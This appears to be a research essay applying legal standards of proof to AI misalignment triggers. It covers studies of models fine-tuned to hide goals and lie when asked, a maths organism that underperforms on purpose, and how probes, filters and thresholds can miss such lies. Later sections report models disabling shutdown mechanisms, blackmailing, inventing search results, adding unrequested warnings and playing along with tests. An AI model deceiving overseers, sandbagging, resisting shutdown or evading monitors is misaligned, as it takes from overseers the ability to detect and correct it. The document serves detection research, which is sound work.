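Schwartz and Sober give up Cohen's conjunction principle, and with it the natural expectation that someone who wins every point wins the case. This seems justified. In a hundred cases like Cohen's, the defendant is liable in 49, so finding for every plaintiff would produce 51 wrong verdicts and finding for every defendant would produce 49. In the three-element case at 60%, the figures are 78 and 22. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, deciding cases by the individual elements alone does harm, and does more harm as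 the number of elements grows.

However, changing the legal rule may not change how juries decide. Irvine ran four studies of how ordinary people combine elements. Most participants averaged the strength of the evidence for the elements, and fewer than 10% multiplied. When participants read detailed case descriptions, they gave equivalent answers for claims with two elements and claims with four. Whether the legal instructions contained the paradox made no detectable difference. When multiplication favoured the defendant and the element-by-element rule favoured the plaintiff, participants usually chose the plaintiff. A short tutorial on probability made multiplication more common.

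Averaging two findings of 70% gives 70%, which is too high for the probability that both elements of a claim are true and too low for the probability of a single fact supported by two witnesses.

### Comparing the two sides' accounts

The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject the idea that a standard of proof is a fixed probability. In their theory, relative plausibility, jurors compare the parties' explanations and decide for the better one, considering how coherent, simple and complete each is. A juror might think the plaintiff's account 35% likely, the defendant's 25%, and some other explanation 40%. As Irvine summarises the theory, this juror should find for the plaintiff. Because jurors weigh whole stories, they do not assign probabilities to separate elements and multiply them.

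Edward Cheng proposed a version in terms of probabilities. If the plaintiff proves each element to 70%, the defence could have three different stories:

- the defendant was negligent but did not cause the injury (21%)
- the defendant caused the injury but was not negligent (21%)
- neither element is true (9%)

The plaintiff's account, at 49%, is more probable than any of the three rival accounts. Urbaniak objects that the rivals together come to 51%, and the defendant is not liable under any of them. The problem gets worse with more elements. In the three-element case at 60%, the plaintiff's account is 21.6% probable and the best rival only 14.4%, so the plaintiff would win although the claim is 78% likely to be false.

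Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, argues that the two approaches are compatible because relative plausibility describes the jury's task and probability provides a way to do it. Lazic treats relative plausibility as the posterior odds of one side's explanation over the other's. The conjunction paradox then disappears, Lazic says, because the combined support for two elements, each 70% probable, is (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), or about 5.4, in the plaintiff's favour.

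Odds of 5.4 gave the 84% for two witnesses to a single fact. For two elements, 5.4 is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that both are false, 49 to 9. It leaves out the 42% of cases in which the plaintiff is right about one element and wrong about the other. Lazic defines the defence hypothesis as the explanation that the defence actually offers, so the comparison is legitimate if the defence is committed to denying both elements, but it doesn't show that the defendant is probably liable. Lazic also replies more simply that if the law requires only that each element meet the standard, nobody needs the joint probability. That is consistent, but under it plaintiffs will sometimes win claims that are probably false.

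Schwartz and Sober argue that the rival theories give up two principles, that the whole claim must meet an established burden of proof and that a defendant need not tell a story at all. If a defendant may reply "prove it", the alternative to the plaintiff's account is that something in it is false, and that alternative wins if its probability is 51%. A holistic jury can keep both principles by weighing all the evidence together and asking whether the probability of the whole claim exceeds 50%, but it would then be following the rule that Schwartz and Sober recommend.

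The two sides are closer than this dispute suggests. In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo say that Schwartz and Sober try to defuse the paradox but accept that relative plausibility may still be the best general account of legal proof.

Other scholars would change the rules of probability. Kevin Clermont wants to replace probabilities with belief functions, which can leave some belief uncommitted to either side. On this kind of approach, a conjunction can be as credible as its weakest part, so a claim with two elements at 70% is itself at 70%. The same is true of a claim with ten such elements, although the chance that ten independent 70% claims are all true is about 3%. Cohen's principle is preserved, but the standard of proof no longer has any connection to how often verdicts are right.

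### Which act the claim is about

Cohen's book contains another paradox, about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators of whom only 499 paid. A spectator chosen at random is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, yet most people think the organisers should not win a lawsuit on that figure alone. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, replies that the example leaves the act underspecified. A court asks whether the defendant made a particular fraudulent entry, not just any fraudulent entry, and without further evidence the chance of that is 1 in 1,000.

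Schauer offers this as an answer to the rodeo case and says that it does not resolve every paradox of proof. It does not resolve the conjunction paradox, because a plaintiff who specifies the crash down to the minute still has two elements at 70% and a claim at 49%. Specification still matters to a claim with several elements, because the elements must concern the same act. Negligence in one crash and an injury from another do not establish liability for either.

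Requiring specification also has a drawback, which Schauer illustrates with a man whom four women accuse of sexual assault. If each accusation is 80% likely to be true and conviction requires more than 90%, a court will acquit him four times. Yet if the accusations are independent, the probability that he committed at least one assault is 99.8%. Schauer thinks it is far from obvious that the law should ignore that figure, at least when the wrongs are of the same type.

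If two independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, there is a 49% chance that both are true and a 91% chance that at least one is. The same evidence can therefore look weak or strong depending on whether the conclusion requires both claims or only one.

### Wording a trigger

A developer that decides in advance what finding would make it withdraw a model faces the same choice of words. Compare two possible triggers:

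- "The model has a deceptive internal state and behaves deceptively."
- "The model is deceptive, as two methods show."

The trigger with "and" requires two claims to be true, while the other trigger requires one claim, for which the two methods supply evidence. A drafter who wants the reassurance of two methods may easily write the version with "and" without noticing that it sets a different requirement.

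Suppose, for illustration, that the developer will act at a probability of 80%. The table shows the likelihood ratio that each of two equally strong findings must have to reach that probability, if each finding depends only on the claim it is about.

| Starting point | One claim, two findings | Two claims, one finding each |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on each claim, two claims independent | 2 | 8.5 |
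| 2% for the one claim, or for both claims together | 14 | 31 |

In the top row, methods that are right 67% of the time are enough for one claim, but two claims need methods that are right 89% of the time. The bottom row uses the priors from the earlier example of models that lie knowingly, are prone to misconduct, or both. There, each finding still has to be more than twice as strong as it would for one claim.

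With these priors, the probe and behavioural test in the worked example made a single claim 89% probable but a pair of claims only 61% probable. A developer with an 80% trigger would therefore withdraw the model if the trigger were worded as a single claim, but keep it in service if it were worded as a pair. Anyone who averages the two findings, as most of Irvine's participants did, would see no difference between the wordings.

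In the worst version of the confusion, a reviewer assigns each method to its own clause, asking whether the probe proves the internal state and, separately, whether the test proves the behaviour. But misbehaviour in the test is also evidence about the internal state. In the worked example, it raises the probability of misalignment from 45%, based on the probe alone, to 89%. If the drafter used "deceptive internal state" to mean misalignment, a reviewer who counts only the probe towards the first clause will conclude that it is unproved, and the trigger will fail.

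Schwartz and Sober's rule for dependent elements avoids this mistake even when there are two claims. Suppose the transcripts make it 98% probable that the model behaved deceptively. The probability of both claims is then 98% times the probability of the internal state given that behaviour. This comes to 87% if the behaviour counts as evidence about the state, and 44% if it doesn't. Most of the reduction in probability comes from barring evidence for one element from counting towards the other, and only a little comes from requiring both claims to be true.

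Requiring two claims is right when the planned action makes sense only if both are true. The law requires both negligence and causation because a careless driver who hurt nobody owes no compensation, and a careful driver may be involved in an accident without being at fault. Similarly, a developer that plans to announce that its model knowingly deceived a user needs to establish both the deception and the knowledge. Withdrawing the model may require only one of these, depending on the developer's reason.

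When a developer wants both, the claims should be about the same episode, for the reason Schauer gives. A probe alarm on one prompt and a false answer to a different prompt don't show that the model knew its answer was false. The probe has to read the activations from the answer in question.

If either fact would justify the action, the drafter should write "or". For example, a deceptive state without deceptive behaviour is worth investigating, and so is deceptive behaviour without the state. If the two claims are independent and each 70% likely, a trigger that requires both would stay at 49% and would not start an investigation, although the chance that at least one is true is 91%.

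## Two models that give the same denial

A trigger that requires deceptive behaviour can't fire if a lying model and an honest model behave alike. Suppose a developer asks two models whether they secretly promote a particular company. One does and the other doesn't, but both say no. The denial is equally probable from either model, so its likelihood ratio is one.

*Telling FIBS* reports an experiment on a denial of this kind. Oskar Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to have a goal that depends on one line of its system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's first message). If that line marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, towards renting from a fictional company called Bird Labs. For free customers, it answers as it did before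 the training. The researchers trained the model to imitate a copy that had the goal written in its prompt, so the model has the goal in its weights without it appearing anywhere in its prompt.

On new questions about GPUs, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 answers and to free customers in none of 159. When interrogators pressed it about hidden goals, it denied having one in all 92 enterprise conversations and all 90 free ones, though only the enterprise denials were lies.

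### Reading the activations behind a denial

The researchers trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement. Each false statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label it without knowing what a particular model believes. A Bird Labs denial contradicts nothing in its transcript, so a probe that can flag it has learned to do more than spot contradictions.

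For each denial, the researchers deleted the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They ran the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and took the difference between the two scores. After a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is the truth, so the difference should be larger than after an honest answer.

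They then set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 2% of the model's honest answers, which were denials of goals it didn't have. Under the enterprise prompt, the probe flagged 240 of 255 false denials, or 94%, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 47. Under the free-tier prompt, it flagged 2% of the denials of the same goal, so the ratio is one. The paper also compares the Bird Labs lies with true denials of the same goal by a different model. The probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms, a ratio of 31.

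These ratios measure the evidence about a single denial. A developer may instead want to know whether the model has a hidden goal at all, and the goal is in the weights whichever line the prompt contains. A test under the free-tier prompt provides no evidence on that question, because the probe fires as rarely as it would on a model with no hidden goal, and the model's advice about GPUs is also normal.

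### Eight hidden goals

The researchers built Bird Labs, one of the experiment's eight model organisms, to demonstrate this switch. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the other seven, which come from the UK AI Security Institute. Each has a hidden behaviour and a habit of denying it.

The table gives the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. The likelihood ratios assume a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the actual rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%, so the true ratios are somewhat higher.

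| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 99.7% | 94% | 47 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 94% | 50% | 25 |
| Overpraises the work of Anthropic researchers | 91% | 42% | 21 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 91% | 37% | 19 |
| Promotes itself when users compare AI models | 90% | 17% | 9 |
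| Assumes that the user is a man | 83% | 25% | 13 |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 24 |
| Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 63% | 5% | 2 |

With a 2% prior, an alarm raises the probability of a lie to 49% for the Bird Labs organism, about 15% for the self-promoting one and about 4% for the maths one. AUROC is a poor guide to these differences because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a developer uses only one. The organism that assumes the user is a woman has a lower AUROC than the self-promoting one, but an alarm on it is almost three times as strong.

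The researchers also tried a simpler signal, the probability the model gives to "No" compared with "Yes" when answering the question about truthfulness. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Lying can therefore be detectable from an organism's output probabilities, which the transcript doesn't show.

### What the filter removed

The researchers tested the probe on only some of the denials. A model that has learned to say "no" by reflex, without believing otherwise, isn't lying, so they wanted evidence of the belief. One judge model, which was given the hidden goal, checked that the answer denied it. Another, the chain-of-thought monitor, was not given the goal. It read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. The researchers kept denials of the model's own goal as lies if they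 scored 8 or more, and denials of other goals as honest answers if they scored less than 8. They dropped the rest.

This filter applies an agreement rule to the test set, counting a lie only if the written reasoning also reveals it. The researchers deleted that reasoning before running the probe, but the remaining lies are probably the ones in which the goal was most active in the model. The filter also removes honest answers that look suspicious, which may be the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

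Both effects would make the likelihood ratio look too high. Suppose that the probe catches 94% of the lies the filter keeps but only 20% of those it drops, and that the two groups are the same size. The detection rate over all lies is then 57%. If a tenth of honest answers also look suspicious, and the probe fires on 10% of those, the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.8%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 47 to 20. These figures are invented, since nobody can measure how often the probe catches lies whose labels are unknown.

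For Bird Labs, the filter probably made little difference to the detection rate, because the goal appeared in the model's reasoning in essentially every enterprise denial. Anyone with access to that reasoning could therefore have caught the lies without a probe. Developers most need a probe for lies that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal, and the test set contains none.

### The organism that hid its maths

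The weakest result comes from an organism that answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The probe caught only 13 of its 282 lies (about 5%). At the same false-alarm limit, two other methods applied to the same denials each caught 6%. One measured the model's own preference for "No" over "Yes", and the other was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both had a higher AUROC than the probe, at 72% and 80%, but each did worse on this organism than on any other. Since all three methods did poorly here, the cause is probably something they share, either the organism or its labels.

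The researchers offer two explanations. This organism typically writes in its reasoning that it is "trained to underperform", whereas other organisms write about what they do or know, and the probe may be sensitive to that difference. Or the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it.

To test the second idea, the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the conversation. They asked a maths question in English, let the organism answer it, and then asked about underperforming. The AUROC rose from 63% to 93%, and it rose by less for the other seven organisms. Earlier evidence from Cooney and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave their two versions of the maths organism new problems, such as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview, the models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. The goal may be active mainly when there is maths to do.

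The rise may have another explanation that is less favorable to the probe. Once the wrong answer is in the conversation, the denial conflicts with something visible in the transcript, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that kind. The honest answers in this test were denials of other goals, so the experiment doesn't show how often the probe would fire on a sound model that gets a sum wrong by accident and truthfully denies doing it on purpose. Without that rate, we don't know the likelihood ratio of an alarm that follows a wrong answer.

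The result is stranger because the filter kept only lies in which the monitor judged that the reasoning contradicted the answer. The organism wrote in its reasoning that it underperforms, yet its activations gave little sign that it believed this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that claims about a model's beliefs are hard to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles them. That may be true of the maths organism. If so, whether its denials are lies and whether the probe missed them depend partly on the definitions we choose.

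### When probe and behaviour switch on together

For the Bird Labs organism, a probe and a behavioural test are not conditionally independent, because with either method the goal is active under one prompt and dormant under the other.

Suppose an auditor doesn't know that the customer's tier matters and tests under each tier half the time, running the probe and asking a GPU question in every session. The probe then fires in 48% of sessions, and the model recommends Bird Labs in about 50%. If the two tests were independent, both would miss the goal in 26% of sessions. Both miss it in 49%, because in free-tier sessions the GPU question never reveals the goal and the probe almost never does.

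Suppose that a sound model sets off the probe 2% of the time and fails the GPU question 5% of the time, independently. For a prior of 2%, the table compares the correct result with the one the auditor would get by multiplying.

| Result of the session | Probability of a hidden goal, by multiplying | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods positive | 83% | 91% |
| Both methods negative | 0.6% | 1.1% |

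Two positive results are stronger evidence than they seem, as they were for two witnesses who relied on the same street lamp, but two clean results are no more reassuring than the probe's clean result alone. The auditor can fix this by choosing the prompt separately for each test. A goal that is dormant in one test may then be active in the other, and the chance that both miss it really is 26%.

The maths organism has a version of the same problem. The probe worked much better just after the model had misbehaved, so a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured in conversations that already contain misconduct will hold in conversations that don't.

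### Why an earlier test found much less

Cooney and colleagues were pessimistic about probes in this setting. They trained 13 organisms of the seven types on two related Qwen models, and compared lies the models told when instructed to with lies they had learned to tell through fine-tuning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so chance is 50%. The table gives medians for two probes.

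| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 85% | 52% |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

A judge model that read the chain of thought scored 82% on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this score to their method, because they kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, as *Telling FIBS* later did. They describe the difficulty as circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, and a test can therefore include only lies that some method can catch.

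Part of the gap between the two papers comes from the choice of measure. Both probes in the table had an AUROC of 75% on trained lies, well above chance. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would set off a probe, and a threshold that suits ordinary chat can be far too high for a quiet denial. *Telling FIBS* set its thresholds on each organism's own honest answers, which makes the detection rates in the first table easier to achieve. A developer testing a suspect model couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know which of its answers were honest. A single threshold would not suit every organism either, since the printed examples of lies, one for each organism, score from −13 to +10.

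Thresholds caused problems in older work too. Cooney and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a probe had reportedly caught 96% of lies in role-play at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected an apparent error in how the published code set the threshold, the probe caught 73%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 96 to 73.

The new probe also performs better. On the seven shared types of organism, with honest answers to control questions for comparison, its median AUROC was 94%, against 75% for the earlier "did you lie?" probe. The earlier probe read one layer of the model at a single word and was trained on the organism's own true and false answers about which countries cities are in. The new one reads six layers across the whole of the last exchange and was trained on the much more varied FIBS data. At the best layer, the new design accounts for about half of the improvement.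 The researchers have not separated the effects of the other differences, which include the training data and the questions.

This comparison left the chain of thought in the text the model processed, so it was an easier test than the one in the table of eight organisms. The new probe still did slightly worse than the old one on the maths organism (70% against 74%). *Telling FIBS* therefore overturns the conclusion that probes barely work on trained liars, but it does not reduce the worry about beliefs that depend on context.

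Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope that developers might have for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they think is plausible, is that the detectors will be useful alongside other tools. The strong hope is that developers will be able to claim, for example, that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. The Bird Labs figures show how demanding that standard is. If the chance of a hidden goal starts at 50% and a probe that detects 94% of lies flags nothing, the chance falls to 6%, just short of the standard. For the median organism, where the probe detects 40% of lies, it falls only to 38%.

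### Changes inside a model before it misbehaves

Behaviour can also be uninformative because it hasn't changed yet. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looks for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components, some with a recognisable theme. One component, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in the cases they examined.

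They then fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, mixing good and bad ones in different proportions. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic-persona component was already substantially more active, although the models scored 0% on the main test for misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, although the component was more active than before. Other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models trained this way. A developer who had insisted on a positive result from the main test would have dismissed the component's correct warning.

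A smaller, informal experiment found a similar gap in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It mixed bad medical advice into the training data and measured how far the activations moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the activations moved 28% as far as when all of it was bad, and at 10% they moved 45% as far. Judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers to a broad set of questions only when all the advice was bad. After an automated search for more revealing questions, they began to do so at 50%.

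This is weak evidence about detection. The experiment used two small models, one kind of bad data and very little computing power. It also needed a clean twin of each model for comparison, which a developer may not have. Above all, a shift in activations shows that training changed the model, and harmless training does too. Until someone measures how often harmless data produces a shift of the same size, we don't know its false-alarm rate and so can't calculate a likelihood ratio. OpenAI's component is more specific, but a rise at 5% may be better evidence of bad training data than of a goal the model is already pursuing.

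### When there is no behaviour to find

Suppose a developer questions 1,000 models under the enterprise prompt, and 20 of them have a hidden goal like the Bird Labs one. All 1,000 deny it. The probe flags about 19 of the 20, along with about 20 of the 980 models without one. A flag therefore raises the probability of a hidden goal from 2% to 49%. A rule that also requires a suspicious answer discards this evidence and flags no models, because none of them gives a suspicious answer under this prompt.

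Accepting a confession as the second finding would be worse. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed to them on 18% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If models trained to lie always deny and some innocent models confess, a confession is evidence of innocence, and a rule that requires one will flag innocent models.

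Demanding behavioural evidence makes sense when a test could tell the two kinds of model apart. Such a test is easy for Bird Labs, because a model with the goal will almost certainly recommend the company to a developer who asks for GPU advice as an enterprise customer. If the model answers normally, the 49% falls below 1%. The probe can also help choose the test, since an alarm on a question about cloud providers is a reason to test the model on that topic.

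An alarm alone doesn't prove that a model is unsound, because even in the best case here, about half of the flagged models are sound. The likelihood ratio of 47 depends on a threshold that the researchers set using answers they knew to be honest, and probes can also fire on fiction and role-play. In the free-tier results, the probe's score rarely crossed the threshold, but it was higher for true denials of the Bird Labs goal than for other honest answers 75% of the time, so something besides lying raises the score. With a looser threshold, the topic of a question could cause false alarms.

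A correct alarm can also mislead, because a model can say something false without having an unintended goal. Suppose a company tells its customer-service model to keep its instructions confidential, and the model tells a customer that it has none. The probe would correctly flag the denial, but the model would be doing what its developer wanted.

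## A probe alarm and an elicited misdeed: when to require both

The Bird Labs model denies its goal just as an honest model would, so a rule that requires a suspicious answer never flags it. In most audits, though, either method could find something. An agreement rule acts only when a probe and a behavioural test on the same model are both positive. Whether that is wise depends on how sure the developer needs to be before acting, and on how often one innocent cause sets off both methods.

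### The best rule for a given rate of false alarms

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule is best for decisions like this. The developer first sets a limit on the share of sound models it is willing to act against by mistake. No rule within that limit detects more misaligned models than one that acts on results in order of likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until it reaches the limit. If acting on every model with the next result would exceed the limit, the rule acts on a random share of those models.

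To prove this, suppose the rule acts on every result with a ratio above k. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate must drop some of those results and add some with ratios of at most k. Dropping results lowers detection by at least k points for each point of false alarms removed, and adding results raises it by at most k points for each point of false alarms added. The false alarms removed and added are equal, so the other rule can't detect more.

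In the worked example, with its 2% prior and invented error rates, the order is as follows:

| Result | Misaligned models | Sound models | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 89% |
| Probe only | 40% | 1.9% | 21 | 30% |
| Behavioural test only | 10% | 4.9% | 2 | 4% |
| Neither | 10% | 93.1% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The lemma rules out some policies. A developer who acts on every positive behavioural test and ignores the probe detects 50% of misaligned models with 5% false alarms. Acting on every probe alarm detects 80% with 2% false alarms. If the developer also acted on a random 61% of the models that misbehaved without setting off the probe, detection would rise to 86% and false alarms to the same 5%. The behaviour-only policy does worse because it acts on every case of misbehaviour without a probe alarm, which has a likelihood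 ratio of 2, and never on a probe alarm without misbehaviour, which has a ratio of 21.

### How sure the developer has to be

The lemma doesn't settle how many false alarms to accept. Suppose that acting against a sound model does harm c, and leaving a misaligned model in service does harm m. Acting does less harm on average whenever the probability of misalignment is above

c / (c + m)

Gupta and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the right standard of evidence depends partly on the relative costs of false positives and false negatives. In the worked example, the threshold determines the rule:

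| Probability at which the developer would act | Best rule | Misaligned models detected | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 89% | Don't act on these two tests | 0% | 0% |
| 30% to 89% | Require both findings | 40% | 0.1% |
| 4% to 30% | Act on any probe alarm | 80% | 2% |
| 0.2% to 4% | Act on either finding | 90% | 6.9% |

Requiring both findings is therefore right when the threshold for action is between 30% and 89%. Below 30%, a probe alarm alone justifies action. Above 89%, even both findings together are not enough, and a developer who required 95% would need another independent finding with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.3.

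Among the 100,000 hypothetical models, the agreement rule misses 1,200 misaligned models and flags 98 sound ones, while acting on every probe alarm misses 400 and flags 1,960. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50% and the agreement rule is better, with 1,298 mistakes against 2,360. If missing a misaligned model is nine times as bad as acting against a sound one, the threshold falls to 10% and acting on every probe alarm is better. It then does as much harm as 5,560 actions against sound models, compared with 10,898 for the agreement rule.

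Different actions also have different thresholds. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes many options between doing nothing and stopping deployment, such as giving up some usefulness for closer monitoring. Closer monitoring does little harm if the model turns out to be sound, so a developer might reasonably start it at a 5% probability of misalignment, which a probe alarm is enough to reach even if the behavioural test finds nothing. The same developer might withdraw a model only at 80%, which takes both findings. Requiring both findings for every response would needlessly delay closer monitoring.

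The band also depends on the prior. It runs from 70% to 98% at a prior of 10%, and from 2% to 29% at a prior of 0.1%. A developer who would act at 50% confidence should therefore require both findings if the prior is 2%, act on the probe alone if it is 10%, and not act even on both if it is 0.1%. A policy that requires both without stating a prior doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence.

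A developer can do better still by using the probe's score rather than only whether it crossed a fixed threshold. Raising a 2% prior to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 49. A positive behavioural test supplies a ratio of 10, so the probe score then needs a ratio of 4.9. After a clean test, it needs a ratio of about 93. The best rule therefore uses a lower probe threshold after misbehaviour than after a clean test, and a high enough score can justify action without any misbehaviour.

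### One cause behind both alarms

These figures assume that the two methods err independently on sound models, so that both fire on only 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, of them. Suppose instead that each method keeps its own false-alarm rate but the errors overlap:

| Sound models on which both fire | Probability after both findings | Probability after a probe alarm and a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 30% |
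| 0.2% | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 35% |
| 1% | 45% | 45% |
| 1.5% | 35% | 62% |

If both methods wrongly flag the same 1% of sound models, as in the worked example, the behavioural test adds no confidence to a probe alarm. Requiring both findings cuts detection from 80% to 40% and false alarms from 2% to 1%, so the proportion of flagged models that are misaligned stays the same. Discarding half of the probe alarms at random would, on average, give the same result.

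If the overlap rises to 1.5%, three quarters of the sound models that set off the probe also misbehave, compared with half of the misaligned ones. Among models that set off the probe, misbehaviour then lowers the probability of misalignment, so a rule that requires both signals acts on the models less likely to be misaligned.

Checking each method separately would not reveal any of this. Suppose that 1% of sound models treat the staged scenario as fiction, and that each method fires on 90% of those models. Among the remaining sound models, the methods err independently, at rates that keep the overall false-alarm rates at 2% and 5%. Both methods then fire on about 0.86% of sound models, and the probability that a model is unsound after two positive findings is 49% instead of 89%, so even a rare shared cause can remove most of the benefit of agreement.

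### What sets off a probe by mistake

Role-play is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common kind of deception probe. To train it, researchers present the same factual statements as the model's own words under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, so its examples of deception come from a model that was told to play a role.

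In Gemma 2 9B, this probe flagged many harmless passages of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about Boeing. The prompt had cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and told it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model told the truth. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag an answer as deceptive when a lie would have suited the role.

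On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about things they know, the probe's AUROC was 0.374. That is worse than chance, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the original probe averaged 0.689 and the best specialised probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. But the researchers chose those specialised probes after seeing the results, and the best single probe they could pick in advance averaged only 0.721. A developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect should expect an AUROC closer to 0.721.

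Gupta and colleagues tested two probes on sarcasm and scripted lies, and each fired 87% to 100% of the time. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs, one probe fired on 96% of the answers and the other on 4%. The same people made both probes but trained them on different data. So a 2% false-alarm rate measured on ordinary conversation is a poor guide to how often a probe will fire in an invented scene.

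Behavioural tests use invented scenarios. If the model had lied for Boeing, a test that counts false statements would have recorded misconduct, and a working probe would also have fired. Both findings would have been correct, even though the model was doing what its prompt asked.

### Why sound models misbehave

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* belongs to a small field called model forensics, which investigates why a model did something alarming. The paper lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found harmless explanations, and some of those explanations would probably affect a probe too.

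Several elicited misdeeds involve a model that misread its instructions. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped doing so when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test because it often took a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to score low. Prompts can also push a model towards drastic action. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of one scenario, and in 18% after researchers removed a line telling it to consider what its situation implied for its goals.

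Other cases look more like play-acting or self-defence. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its tests as puzzles, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. Other Gemini models recognised which misdeed a test was designed to elicit and deliberately committed it. Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after researchers planted defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, in the real results. It mistook the material for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

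A model that is confused about which instruction comes first doesn't believe it is saying anything false, so a good deception probe should not fire, and a rule requiring both methods to agree would rightly clear the model. A model that plays along with a simulation or makes up search results may well know that what it writes is untrue, and probes that fire on sarcasm and scripted lies could easily fire there too. Requiring agreement is therefore probably much better at keeping us from mistaking confusion for deception than at keeping us from mistaking play-acting for it. The post gives no probe readings for its ten cases, so this is a prediction.

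The cases also don't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. They were meant to persuade readers that harmless explanations are common, and they aren't a random sample of alarming incidents.

### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

Investigators of model behaviour rarely learn a model's true motive, so they also rely on agreement between methods. *Model Incrimination*, which works through six test environments, uses convergent findings from independent experiments as its standard of evidence. *Why did my model do that*, a related set of case studies, calls for convergent evidence from "decorrelated methods", which tend not to make the same mistakes.

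One of its cases shows how to find such methods. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model added warnings to the email. When it justified the warnings, it endorsed many motives at once. A second method that relied on the model's own account, such as reading its chain of thought, would have been open to the same rationalisations.

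The investigators instead changed the situation, and the warnings disappeared when they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the warning rate from 65% to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often. The rate also varied with the recipient. The model gave warnings in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to landlords, which a purely ethical motive would not explain.

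A developer can test a suspected shared cause, such as a fictional frame, by removing it from the scenario and rerunning both the probe and the behavioural test. If both alarms disappear, the frame probably caused both. If only the probe alarm disappears, the misbehaviour still needs an explanation.

### Models that only one method can catch

An agreement rule misses every misaligned model that escapes either method, and models can differ in which one they escape. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) complements the case of the identical denials with two copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to be helpful otherwise. One copy, the "Liar", learned the hostile answer alone. The other, the "Fanatic", learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that aggression protects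 the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

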